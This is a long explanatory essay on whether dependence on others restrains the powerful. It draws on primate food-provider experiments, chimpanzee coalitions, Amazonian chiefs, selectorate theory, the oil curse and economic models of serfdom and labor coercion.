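Several researchers have done what field studies cannot, which is to change how useful an animal is while leaving everything else about it alone. They trained monkeys to provide food for their group. The provider is no stronger than before and has no new rival to support. If other animals treat it better, they probably do so because they want the food.

Stammbach (1988), in *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, first made sure that every member of a colony of long-tailed macaques could get food from a machine by pulling a lever. He then trained eight lower-ranking monkeys, one after another and each in a smaller subgroup, to operate a machine with three levers that had to be pulled in the right order. When one of these specialists got the sequence right, the machine released food that others could eat too.

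The monkeys that tried to share in the rewards were mainly high-ranking. At first they chased the specialist away from the food site, but they did this less as the trials went on and soon let it sit near them. Some began to follow the specialist when it walked towards the machine, or even to get there first, so they had apparently learned what it was about to do.

Other monkeys also groomed the specialist more and stayed near it during the part of each trial when the machine was switched off and the specialist could not produce any food. Where a relationship changed, the change was usually greater in animals that had gained more food. Stammbach had predicted several changes, but only 7 of the 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey showed all of them.

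Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing restraint, because the stronger animals had been chasing a weaker one away and then largely stopped. Training did not make the specialist any more able to hurt them, so fear is a poor explanation. A dominant macaque could seize food once it appeared but could not seize the ability to operate the levers, which gave the specialist a protection that Hume's weak creatures lacked. Feldblum and colleagues likewise described support in fights as a resource that nobody can take by force.

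The macaques may have understood very little of this. Chasing the specialist stopped the food, and an animal can learn to avoid that without understanding what another monkey knows. This hardly matters for the question of restraint. If a dominant animal stops attacking a weaker one because it gets less food when it attacks, need is still restraining it.

Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers in wild vervet monkeys*, added a test of what happens when the provider has a competitor. In each of two wild groups in South Africa, they set up a food container that opened only for one low-ranking female, and when it opened the whole group could eat. They then compared how much grooming she received with how much she gave over the next hour. Once she controlled the food, she received more grooming relative to what she gave.

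Next they added a second container, which another low-ranking female could open. She also began to receive relatively more grooming, and in both groups the original provider lost part of what she had gained. The original provider was no weaker or worse at her job, and the group was not short of food, but the others needed her less. This is what Emerson predicted for his two playmates when a third child moved in. It is the best evidence from any primate that good treatment depends on how replaceable an animal is, though it comes from only four providers in two groups.

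However, grooming is a favour, and more of it does not show that dominant monkeys were less aggressive. A monkey could be groomed more and still be driven away from other food. Grooming also doesn't have to be immediate payment. In a more recent experiment, *What you have, not who you know*, one female could open a feeder box. Before then, she received slightly more grooming than she gave, with a balance of 4. Afterwards the balance was 18, while the group average stayed near zero. Only 2 of the 22 grooming bouts took place within an hour of the box being opened, so the other monkeys were probably not just grooming her while they waited for a meal. The result was only narrowly statistically significant.

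The newest of these experiments, reported in *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, tested how long such popularity lasts. Researchers gave one adult male in each of three groups, two wild and one in a zoo, a food box that only he could operate. Guinea baboon females live in small units attached to a particular male. The females in the provider's unit groomed him ten times as much as before, and those who ate more from the box groomed him more. Within two weeks of losing the box, he received no more grooming than he had at the start.

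The researchers wanted to know whether the females would treat the provider as a generally skilled forager and keep courting him once the food was gone. Evidently they did not, because they had valued the food rather than his skill at getting it. The experiment is less informative about restraint, because male baboons are much larger than females and did not need their protection. Aggression near the provider also rose fourfold as the females competed to be close to him. Animals can fight over a provider, which might be dangerous if the provider is weaker than they are.

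*Strategic mate choice in Guinea baboons* (idw, 2025) reports that members of the wider group also ate from the box but treated the provider no differently, possibly because they had less competition for food that another male controlled. If they could eat without being on good terms with him, he could not demand anything in return, so he would be useful to them but have no leverage over them.

### When alphas lose their allies

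The provider experiments show that need can improve the treatment of animals that threaten nobody. An alpha chimpanzee's allies can be extremely dangerous, so the experiments do not show that need is what restrains him. Luit's second period as alpha at Arnhem lasted about ten weeks. One night in September 1980, Nikkie and Yeroen attacked him in the males' sleeping quarters. They bit off his testicles and several of his toes, and he died of his injuries. Neither Nikkie nor Yeroen was badly hurt.

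Luit had probably been the strongest of the three, and he had no adult male ally when his former rivals made up. His death closely matches Hobbes's description of weak men joining together to kill a strong one. By Emerson's reasoning, though, Yeroen stood to lose from it. As long as Luit was alive, Yeroen could threaten to support him, so Nikkie had to keep Yeroen satisfied. With Luit dead, Yeroen would need another male he could threaten to support.

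Similar attacks have occurred in the wild, where victims have more room to escape. Goblin, an alpha at Gombe, suffered such severe injuries to his testicles in a 1989 fight that researchers suspected he was sterile afterwards. At Mahale in 2011, several males killed the alpha, Pimu, after he started a fight with the second-ranking male. Foudouko, a former alpha at Fongoli in Senegal, lost his rank after his main ally was injured. He spent years at the edge of the community, and in 2013 other chimpanzees killed him. An alpha who shares matings may be doing so in return for help, but sharing may also make his companions less likely to combine against him.

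An alpha who is generous out of fear should favor his most dangerous rivals, while one who is generous because he needs allies should favor his most useful supporters. At Kanyawara, the alpha was most tolerant of his regular supporters. At Mahale, Kalunde gave meat to old males and some females, as Ntologi had before him. Old males pose little threat by themselves, so this sharing looks more like a way to get support than a response to fear, though an old male who joins a rival can still give that rival the advantage.

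Meat sharing among chimpanzees at Gombe suggests a different motive. How much meat one chimpanzee gave another was unrelated to how much the two groomed or how often they were near each other. One explanation is that owners give up scraps because defending a carcass from persistent beggars takes effort. This is a very mild form of restraint by fear, in which the weaker animal makes a small nuisance of itself until the owner gives way.

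Relations between the sexes are a stronger test of whether being needed protects the weaker side. Males cannot reproduce without females, and in both chimpanzees and bonobos the males are larger. Male chimpanzees nevertheless attack females often. *Sexually Coercive Male Chimpanzees Sire More Offspring* (2014), an earlier analysis of the Gombe records, found that high-ranking males who were more aggressive towards a female were more likely to father her young. Needing females did not restrain these males, and aggression seems to have helped them reproduce, because a female chimpanzee usually has little support against them.

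Female bonobos support each other against males. In an account reposted by the Primate Rescue Center, four males were leaping around and displaying to a receptive female when three older, high-ranking females charged out from below. Together with the receptive female, they chased the males through the trees, then cornered and grabbed the alpha. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck and colleagues, 2025), which draws on decades of observations from six wild communities, reports that females directed about 85 per cent of their coalitions against males.

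Males in both species need females for the same purpose, but only bonobo females can regularly punish them for using force. The species differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coalitions. But it suggests that being needed gives females little protection by itself, and that bonobo males hold back largely because they fear females acting together. Coalitions also give a female more leverage from being needed, because she is better able to refuse a male when she can call for help.

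### Animals whose help is worth little

An alpha who holds back only to keep his allies has no reason to hold back from animals that cannot help him. There is less evidence about these animals, partly because researchers have been more interested in animals that succeed. The Kanyawara alpha treated males who did not support him more harshly, which fits the idea that alphas hold back because they need allies. A comparison of two chimpanzee communities also found that males exchanged grooming for support in the community with a steep hierarchy, where high-ranking males' support was more valuable, but not in the one with a shallow hierarchy.

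But males in both communities groomed those who groomed them, and the three Gombe alphas did not groom low-ranking males noticeably less than high-ranking ones. This may still be partly because alphas need grooming, which a low-ranking male can provide as well as anyone else. It may also reflect friendship or habit, which would protect an animal even when it was not particularly useful.

It is harder to observe how alphas behave when they don't need other adult males, because most chimpanzee communities have hostile neighbours. Males normally stay in their birth community for life and defend its territory together. But the community at Bossou, in Guinea, was small and isolated, and had little occasion to fight neighbours. Most young chimpanzees there, males as well as females, disappeared around the time they matured. *Demographic parameters and life history of chimpanzees at Bossou* attributes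 this mainly to the habitat's limited capacity, which probably forced many to leave, though some may have died. It also points out that alphas elsewhere may need mature males to help defend resources. If Bossou's alphas did not, they had less reason to tolerate young males who would soon compete with them for food and females.

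## Do chiefs and rulers who need their followers treat them better?

An alpha chimpanzee's companions can desert him for a rival but can seldom move away, whereas human followers often can. A chief whose people can join another band may lose their help even if no one attacks him, so small human groups are a good place to look for leaders restrained by their need for followers.

### Chiefs who cannot give orders

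In the dry season of 1938, the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss travelled among the Nambikwara of western Brazil. They still governed themselves then, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *An introduction to three Nambikwara ethnohistories*. They lived in villages and grew food in gardens during the rainy season, then split into small bands in the dry season and wandered in search of game and wild plants. Each band had a chief, who chose the route, organised the hunting and gathering, and dealt with other bands.

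The chiefs described in Lévi-Strauss's *The Social and Psychological Aspects of Chieftainship in a Primitive Tribe* (1944) had many duties but no means of making anyone obey them. If a chief was too demanding, claimed too many women or failed to find food, families would leave and join a band they thought better run. If his band lost too many people to feed or protect itself, he had to give up his position and join someone else's band.

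A chief owned little more than anyone else, but people expected him to give them what they asked for. When Lévi-Strauss gave chiefs presents such as knives and beads, other members of the band soon had them all. Once, when food was short and the band had stopped looking for any, the chief and one of his wives spent the day collecting grasshoppers and came back in the evening with baskets full of them.

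In return, a chief could have several wives, while most men had one. In such small bands this left some young men with none. Lévi-Strauss saw it as a bargain in which each man gave up the security of having a wife and the whole band gained the security of having a leader. The women bore much of the burden of this bargain but had no part in making it. Lévi-Strauss also heard of men who had refused to become chief despite this reward.

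When a family left a Nambikwara chief's band, he lost its labour and company. The family did him no other harm unless it joined a hostile band, which was possible because Nambikwara bands sometimes fought each other. He mostly stood to lose help, so he seems to have been generous more because he needed his followers than because he feared them. His followers also had room to leave. Lévi-Strauss's *La politique étrangère d'une société primitive* (1949) describes a small population with a large territory.

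The case calls for some caution because Lévi-Strauss stayed only for months, and *Amazonia and the progress of ethnology* reports that later researchers revised virtually all his South American results.

In *Society Against the State*, the French anthropologist Clastres argued that chiefs like these were typical of lowland South America. In his account, a chief had to keep the peace, speak well and give things away, but nobody had to obey him. Clastres rejected Lévi-Strauss's view that the chief and his followers were making a trade, because a chief's gifts and speeches were worth far less than the several wives he received. He concluded that these societies deliberately kept power outside ordinary exchange so that a chief could hold office without controlling anyone, and that they had no state because they actively prevented one from forming.

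In one of his examples, Apaches followed Geronimo to avenge a massacre in which Mexican soldiers had killed Geronimo's family. When he wanted more wars, nearly all of them refused to join him, and he could recruit only a few young men. The Apaches could restrain Geronimo just by staying at home, whereas Boehm's egalitarian bands were prepared to kill an overbearing leader.

Critics have pointed out that a chief's weakness does not make everyone else free. In many Amazonian societies, people feared shamans more than chiefs, and men had considerable power over women. The main objection is to Clastres's explanation that people deliberately kept their chiefs weak. Some native South Americans did have rulers. The Andes had states, and archaeologists have found signs of large, unequal societies along parts of the Amazon. If chiefs were weak only where followers could easily move away, the ease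 of leaving may explain their weakness, whether or not anyone had decided to keep them weak.

### The price of leaving

Biologists have modelled this possibility. In *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, Powers and Lehmann (2014) asked how people who had long kept would-be rulers in check came to accept despots after farming began. Force is a poor explanation for the first step, because a leader needs a surplus to pay his enforcers, and he has none until people follow him.

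Their model is a computer simulation of people living in 50 separate places. In each generation, the people in a place try to produce a surplus together, for instance by digging an irrigation system. Some prefer to have a leader and some do not. Among those who do, the simulation picks one at random to lead, and the rest follow. Children inherit their parents' preferences, with occasional random changes, and people who get more of the surplus tend to leave more descendants. Four quantities matter most:

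| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **h** | Whether a person prefers to have a leader (1) or not (0) |
| **z** | The share of the surplus that the leader keeps |
| **d** | The largest share that a follower's children will tolerate before they leave |
| **C** | The chance that a person who leaves dies before reaching another group |

Larger groups find it harder to coordinate. In a group of n people, the chance of producing a surplus is

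e^(−γn)

where γ is smaller if the group has a leader. In one set of simulations, γ was 0.01 with a leader and 0.1 without. A group of 20 would then produce a surplus 82 per cent of the time if it had a leader but only 14 per cent of the time if it did not. If we ignore diminishing returns, followers in such a group get more than they would without a leader unless he keeps over 83 per cent of the surplus. In another set, γ was 0.02 without a leader, so a leaderless group of 20 would succeed 67 per cent of the time. Followers would then be worse off if the leader kept more than about 18 per cent, and in those simulations hierarchy did not take hold.

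These figures show how much a leader could take while leaving followers better off than they would be without him. How much he actually takes depends on how dangerous it is to leave. A leader who keeps more of the surplus has more children, which makes one of them more likely to lead next. But he also gains from having more followers, because a larger group produces a larger surplus, and a follower's children leave if z is greater than d. When leaving carried no risk, followers who left readily did best, so leaders had to share most of the surplus. As leaving became more dangerous, followers came to tolerate greedier leaders, and leaders became greedier.

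Group growth also made it hard to go back to living without a leader. Surpluses let groups grow from about 40 people without a leader to as many as 80 with one, and the larger groups crowded out anyone nearby who tried to do without one. When surpluses produced little growth, hierarchy appeared and then collapsed.

Powers and Lehmann also varied how far a leader could turn the surplus into extra children of his own. They suggested that leaders could do this less where followers could resist coercion, for example by forming coalitions. Leaders who could do it more took more, even if the cost of leaving stayed the same. In the model, followers' ability to leave and their ability to resist therefore separately affect how much the leader takes.

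A leader gains as much from the work of trapped followers as from the work of followers who can walk away, yet he gives the trapped ones less. So a leader's need for followers protects them only if they can take their help elsewhere. Powers and Lehmann say that the followers of despots tolerate them voluntarily, because followers who left more readily had fewer surviving descendants. But if a group is hard to leave, this is partly because many of those who leave die on the way.

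Paul Hooper and colleagues had already concluded from a simpler model in 2010 that leaders should become more despotic as switching to another leader becomes harder. The historical evidence that Powers and Lehmann cite also fits this conclusion. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro observed that early states arose in Peru's narrow valleys, where mountains and desert hemmed farmers in, but less readily in the Amazon basin, where farmers could clear land elsewhere. The economist Robert Allen similarly argued that the desert on either side of the Nile helped Egypt's pharaohs extract a large surplus from farmers. Irrigation can trap people too, because a family that moves away loses its water supply.

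But researchers already knew these cases when they built the model, so the cases are not an independent test of it. A larger gap, according to Boehm's comments in Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014), is that archaeologists have good descriptions of societies before and after the transition but none of the transition itself. The same evidence could also support other causes. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) emphasises food stores and weapons, which let one person control large quantities of resources.

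### Rulers who cannot see the harvest

A ruler who taxes farmers needs them to grow food, and he also needs to know how much they have grown. Suppose a village harvests either 100 sacks of grain or 60, and needs 50 to live on. If the ruler always takes 10, the villagers will survive, but in good years he misses out on another 40. If he always takes 50, they will starve or run away in bad years. He can't rely on the villagers to tell him how the harvest went, because they would keep more grain by saying it was poor.

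One solution is to let people who know how good the harvest was take part in government. They may agree to pay more in good years if they have a say in how the ruler spends the money. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, proposed this as one reason so many early rulers governed with councils. The ruler needs the farmers' information and, as with the trained macaques' skill, cannot simply take it.

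Ahmed and Stasavage tested the idea with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of well-described societies from around the world that anthropologists chose to be largely independent of each other. Nobody recorded how much these rulers knew about harvests, so Ahmed and Stasavage estimated it from how much the calories that crops could produce varied from place to place within each society's area. A ruler who has seen one field can guess the yield of the next if the land is uniform, but not if it varies a great deal. Societies with highly variable land were significantly more likely to have councils (Visnjic 2020, *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy*).

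Rulers do not choose their soil, so councils are unlikely to have caused the variation in land. But the test is indirect, because variable land may also encourage trade or make a territory harder to conquer, and either could favour councils.

We can also infer little from the existence of a council about how a ruler treated most of his subjects. A Cato Institute review of Stasavage's later book gives the Huron of north-eastern North America as a fairly open example. A Huron village had a chief and a council of clan chiefs, and apparently anyone could come and speak. According to the review, about a third of societies had a council at the central level, and an estimated two thirds of councils had broad participation. Where participation was narrower, a ruler could in principle satisfy a few landowners who knew what the peasants produced, while the peasants had no say.

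Rulers could also send officials to measure the land and its yield. Ahmed and Stasavage found evidence that bureaucracies and councils were alternatives, as we should expect if rulers consulted people because they needed information. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) discusses the tools these officials used, including Chinese land registers with maps that looked like fish scales and Aztec symbols for soil types. He also argues that early democracy died out in the Middle East under the Umayyad and Abbasid caliphs, who had taken over an existing tax administration from the Persians. This case comes closer to showing restraint end when rulers gain another source of information, though the caliphs' conquests also changed much else.

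In Stasavage's account, councils were also more likely where communities were small and people could leave. Rulers who needed their subjects to fight had another reason to make concessions. But military service is an ambiguous case, because a ruler who arms his subjects both needs them more and has more reason to fear them.

### How many supporters a ruler must satisfy

La Boétie's tyrant needed all his subjects but paid only his helpers. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow turned a similar observation into a general theory of government. They distinguished two groups within each country. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader and so could become one of the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the supporters the leader actually needs to stay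 in power. In a military dictatorship it may be a hundred officers, while in a democracy it may be about half the voters.

Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as clean water and the rule of law, which benefit everyone. An invented example shows how the size of the coalition affects the choice. A country has 400,000 people, and its ruler has 1,000,000 coins to spend. A water system would cost 500,000 coins and be worth 10 coins to each inhabitant, or 4,000,000 in total.

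If the ruler needs the support of 100 officers, he could give each of them 10,000 coins. Building the water system would cut this to 5,000 and give each officer water worth 10 coins, so they would rather have the money. If he needs 100,000 voters, he can give each only 10 coins. Building the system would cost each voter 5 coins and provide water worth 10, so they would rather have the water. Supporters begin to prefer the water when there are more than 50,000 of them, because at that number the cost to each equals the benefit.

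The ruler gives no weight to people outside the coalition in this calculation. When he needs 100,000 voters, the other 300,000 people get water only because he has no practical way to supply it to his supporters alone, but they and everyone else outside the coalition get nothing when he needs just 100 officers. He may well depend on the work and taxes of these 399,900 people, but he can use the officers to obtain both.

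The size of the selectorate matters because it determines how easily the ruler can replace his supporters. Suppose a rival who will also need 100 supporters once he is in power asks one of the 100 officers to change sides. The rival can't credibly promise to keep him, because he may later prefer someone else. If 200 people are eligible and all are equally likely to be chosen, the officer has a one in two chance of receiving 10,000 coins, worth 5,000 on average. If 200,000 people are eligible, his chance is one in 2,000, worth 5 coins on average. The present ruler can keep the officer's loyalty by paying slightly more than 5,000 coins in the first case and slightly more than 5 in the second.

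In one comparison, a ruler always needs exactly 100 supporters, but he pays them a thousand times less when many others could do the job. Seneca and Burrus were in a similar position under Nero. Selectorate theory implies that the public does worst when a ruler needs few supporters, and that even those supporters do badly when he can choose them from a large pool.

The theory's best-known illustration is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and also personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908. He needed a fairly broad coalition to govern Belgium, which became more democratic during his reign. He needed little more than his private army, the Force Publique, to hold the Congo, and he used that army to plunder it. His character cannot explain why he treated the two populations so differently, since he ruled both. But racism and distance from public scrutiny could explain part of the difference,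 along with the size of his coalitions.

More systematic tests have produced mixed results. *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which leaders divided their group's winnings before its members decided whether to keep their leader. Leaders who needed large coalitions relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed small ones were more likely to reward particular people. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared Tanzanian districts. Those with larger coalitions had better access to health care and more homes with electricity, while those with smaller ones received more maize vouchers and road construction, though it is debatable whether a road is a private good.

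Comparisons between countries are less convincing, because countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, which differ from dictatorships in many other ways. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the 2003 book had used a biased statistical method to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. When they re-estimated the book's main results with a correct method, the most important ones disappeared. The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicted how leaders spent money.

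Arena and Nicoletti showed that, without some peculiar modelling choices, the theory does not clearly predict that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. They may instead provide club goods, which benefit a whole group but exclude everyone else. If so, people outside the coalition would lose even the accidental benefit of the water system.

### When oil replaces taxes

A ruler who lives off taxes needs many people to work and pay, while one who lives off oil needs wells, buyers and a fairly small number of workers, many of whom he can hire from abroad. If rulers make concessions because they need taxpayers, they should make fewer when oil money arrives. The people are no weaker than before, so this is a large-scale version of the test in which the powerful find a substitute for those they needed.

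In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. He suggested three reasons. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spend heavily on patronage, so people have less cause to demand a say in government. It also pays for security forces. And it can make a country rich without the changes in education and employment that usually help people to organise.

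Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. They argued that countries with oil might have been undemocratic for other reasons, so researchers should follow each country over time. Using data going back to 1800, they looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. More resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of these countries and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no harmful effect when they used statistical models that allowed for lasting differences between countries.

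Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. Their main point was that before the 1970s, a country could have plenty of oil while its ruler still depended on taxes. A few large Western companies, sometimes called the Seven Sisters, controlled most of the oil trade and kept much of the profit until governments renegotiated the companies' contracts or seized their assets. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

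They therefore compared how often dictatorships became democracies before and after the change. The table gives the chance of this happening in any one year. A country counts as having oil if it produced more than $100 worth per person.

| | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| **1940–1980** | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| **1981–2002** | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to how often countries became democratic, but afterwards countries without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Among countries that produced more than $500 worth of oil per person, the rate after 1980 was 0.74 per cent, about a fifth of the rate for other countries.

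The oil countries' rate hardly changed between the two periods, while the other countries' rate more than doubled. Haber and Menaldo missed this difference because they compared oil countries with their own past. Many oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but much less so than countries without oil. This suggests that oil money mainly let rulers resist pressures that other dictators gave in to, rather than making them harsher.

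Andersen and Ross acknowledged that they could not prove governments' new control of oil profits was the cause. The size of the effect also depends on when they assumed the change took place. They calculated that when yearly oil income rises by about $2,600 per person, a country's democracy score falls over five years by one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, or by nearly five if it came in 1984.

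Later research has generally supported Ross's side. Haber and Menaldo's data had many gaps, and once researchers estimated the missing values statistically, oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross reports that most published studies are consistent with harmful effects of some kind, while a handful call the effects illusory. He adds that researchers still disagree about the mechanisms. *Refining the Oil Curse* reports that some scholars think the harm depends on conditions such as the quality of a country's institutions.

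Some oil rulers provide well for their people. Several Gulf monarchies charge little tax and provide generous subsidies and public jobs. They don't need their citizens' money, so a need for taxes cannot explain this generosity. Fear of unrest or a sense of duty might. But citizens have no way to insist on these benefits, because they pay little that they could threaten to withhold.

A ruler's source of income also affects how he responds to the threat of revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, studied leaders who faced this threat. Such a leader can give people more public goods, or he can suppress the freedoms that help them organise, such as free assembly. Suppression also makes people less productive, which reduces the revenue of a leader who taxes their work. Leaders whose income required little labour from citizens, such as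 oil money or foreign aid, were more likely to suppress these freedoms. A threat of revolution therefore seems more likely to win concessions from a leader who needs his people's work.

Even a ruler funded by oil needs soldiers and officials, at least until machines can do their jobs. Oil income is associated with higher military spending in dictatorships and with a lower risk that a rival elite group will overthrow the ruler. Selectorate theory would predict this if the ruler spends the money on the few people whose support he needs.

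Oil seems to have much less effect where people already have political power. Andersen and Ross cite research showing that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its voters could still remove a government that now depended less on their taxes.

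## When does needing people lead the strong to coerce them?

Rulers who need people do not necessarily treat them well, even though rulers who stopped needing taxpayers seem to have conceded less to them. A slave owner might be ruined without his slaves, yet he pays them nothing beyond their keep and may whip them. This is the most serious objection to the idea that need restrains the strong. Needing someone's help gives a strong party a reason to secure it, whether by payment or by force.

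### Free land and unfree peasants

The economist Evsey Domar thought that people were most likely to lose their freedom where their labour was scarcest. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), he based this idea on a Russian historian's account of how peasants became serfs.

From the late fifteenth century, Moscow was often at war with Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. It could not pay for a large army out of taxes, so it gave land to its soldiers, who were supposed to live off the work of the peasants there. But peasants were few and free to leave. After 1552, Russian conquests along the Volga opened up better land, and many peasants moved there. Landowners competed for those who remained, and magnates lured peasants away from ordinary soldiers by offering them privileges and protection. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and between 1550 and 1650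 it gradually did, turning free peasants into serfs.

Some invented figures show why the soldiers could not simply have offered better terms. Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain on land that anyone may farm. Nobody will work for a landowner who offers much less than 100, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left. Even if landowners hold all the land, there is so much of it that they will bid against each other for workers until wages are again close to 100. But if the law forbids families to leave, the bidding stops, and a landowner can let each family keep only the 50 sacks it needs to survive and take the other 50. Domar pointed out that Russian serfs survived, and even increased in number, while working for themselves half the time or less.

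Evsey Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, so it had no large class of idle landowners. Russia kept both its free land and its landowners by making its peasants serfs.

Before serfdom, landowners badly wanted the peasants' labour, and the peasants had somewhere else to go. Emerson's theory says a weak party needs these two advantages. For a while these advantages helped the peasants, who won privileges from the magnates as concessions. But needing labour also gave the soldiers a reason to take away the peasants' alternatives, and the government was willing to help the soldiers do it.

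In Domar's account of how slavery ends, masters stop coercing people once free labour becomes cheap, so slaves "become free provided they stay poor". He assumed that free workers produce more than slaves because they are better motivated. An owner will still keep his slaves unless the extra output from free workers exceeds the extra cost of paying them. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and a slave 80, and the slave's keep costs 30. If the free worker's wage is 60, freeing the slave gains the owner 20 in output but costs him 30 more in pay, so he refuses. If the population grows until free workers will accept 35, he still gains 20 but pays only 5 more, so he agrees.

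Domar thought that serfdom required a government willing to restrict movement as well as scarce labour. Without such a government, free land produces free farmers. He admitted that he could not fully explain why the northern states, which had plenty of land, never used slaves in large numbers. He also could not show that peasants in Poland-Lithuania had migrated before landowners enserfed them. Some may have been fleeing serfdom, in which case serfdom partly caused the depopulation of the central areas.

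### After the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in the late 1340s tested the theory that scarce labour leads to serfdom. It killed a large part of the population but left the land intact, so labour suddenly became scarce. In western Europe, landlords' control over peasants weakened, contrary to the theory, because peasants who were in demand could insist on better terms or leave for a town. Many historians date the decline of serfdom there from this period.

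Domar conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining this. For England, he first considered whether landlords had switched from crops to sheep, which need few workers. But English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400, so he dropped that explanation and turned to politics. The plague probably killed a larger share of the peasants on some estates than on others. Landlords who had lost most of their peasants would want peasants to be free to move, at least until they had attracted replacements, while landlords who had lost few would want to keep them where they were. Such a divided class was unlikely to push a government into restoring serfdom. Richard II's government did pass laws against the peasants, but Domar judged them half-hearted, and they did not work.

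If he was right, English peasants benefited because the landlords who needed them were divided. Each landlord wanted workers as much as any Russian soldier did. But employers can coerce a whole class of people only if they stop hiring each other's runaways, and an employer desperate for workers is tempted to take them in.

Populations also fell east of the Elbe, yet labour obligations there grew heavier over the following centuries, in what historians call the second serfdom. Robert Brenner emphasised this contrast in 1976, when he criticised historians who explained the end of western serfdom by scarce labour alone. Evidence from European colonies is also mixed on whether scarce labour leads to coercion. Europeans brought slaves to Caribbean islands after the native population had collapsed, which fits Domar's view. But Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that European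 colonisers were more likely to set up coercive institutions where people were numerous.

### When force pays

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. The model starts with an employer who already controls a worker, as a landlord controls a serf, so employers do not compete to recruit.

The employer first decides how much to spend on force, which may mean guards, confiscated identity papers or influence over the courts. At the same time he offers terms, consisting of a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The worker can refuse and run away. If she does, she gets her outside option, U, but suffers the force, g, on the way out, so escape is worth

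U − g

to her. If she accepts, she decides how hard to work. The employer cannot observe her effort directly, only whether the work succeeds, and harder work makes success more likely.

The employer has to offer the worker terms at least as good for her as escape. Each unit of force makes escape worse, so it lets him cut the wage he promises for success by the same amount. He pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so force saves him more when success is frequent. Hard work succeeds more often, so an employer who wants it has more reason to use force than one who is content with light work.

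In a simplified example, a good harvest comes 40 per cent of the time with light work and 80 per cent of the time with hard work. The landlord must promise 10 coins after a good harvest, on top of the worker's outside option, to get light work, and 25 to get hard work. Each unit of force lowers the promised payment by one coin, which saves him 0.4 coins on average with light work and 0.8 with hard work. Each extra unit of force costs more than the last, with g units costing g²/50 coins in total. He therefore does best by using 10 units with light work, at a cost of 2 coins, and 20 units with hard work, at a cost of 8.

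After these reductions, he promises U for light work and U + 5 for hard work. If a good harvest is worth V, his average profit is

light work: 0.4 × (V − U) − 2

hard work: 0.8 × (V − U − 5) − 8

Hard work is more profitable when V − U is greater than 25. Suppose a plague makes labour scarce in two regions. Less grain reaches the market, so its price rises and V goes up. Employers elsewhere also need workers, so U goes up.

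| | V | U | V − U | Profit, light work | Profit, hard work | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **West, before** | 30 | 4 | 26 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 20 |
| **West, after** | 34 | 10 | 24 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 10 |
| **East, before** | 26 | 2 | 24 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 10 |
| **East, after** | 36 | 4 | 32 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 20 |

In the west, the worker's outside option rises by more than the price of grain does, so the landlord settles for light work and halves the force he uses. In the east, the price rises by more, so he demands hard work and doubles the force. The western worker gains because her outside option rises by 6 coins and the force against her falls by 10. The eastern worker's outside option also improves, but she ends up 8 coins worse off.

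Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggested that something like this happened after the plague. Western peasants could escape to growing towns, but eastern towns were fewer and weaker, so labour scarcity improved peasants' alternatives less there. Meanwhile, western Europe's demand for eastern grain made eastern peasants' labour more valuable. The explanation is plausible, but the two economists fitted it to a contrast historians already knew and did not measure how much prices or peasants' alternatives had changed.

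Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* applies the same framework to 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Studying one serf society let them control for political differences that confuse comparisons between countries. Villages with more land per worker faced more coercion on balance, as Domar would have expected, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. This is better evidence for Domar than the Russian story, but Bohemian landlords already had the legal power to coerce. A shortage of workers may lead landlords to use such power more, but that does not explain how they got it.

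In the model, an employer uses less force on workers who are more tempted to leave. A worker with good alternatives is expensive to keep, so the employer settles for less effort from her, and force then saves him less. Armed groups seem to show a similar pattern. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) describes work by Blattman and Bernd Beber on why some rebel groups kidnap recruits while others reward them. They reasoned that capable people know they have good alternatives and will run away if coerced, so force is useful mainly against people who are easier to trick or frighten.

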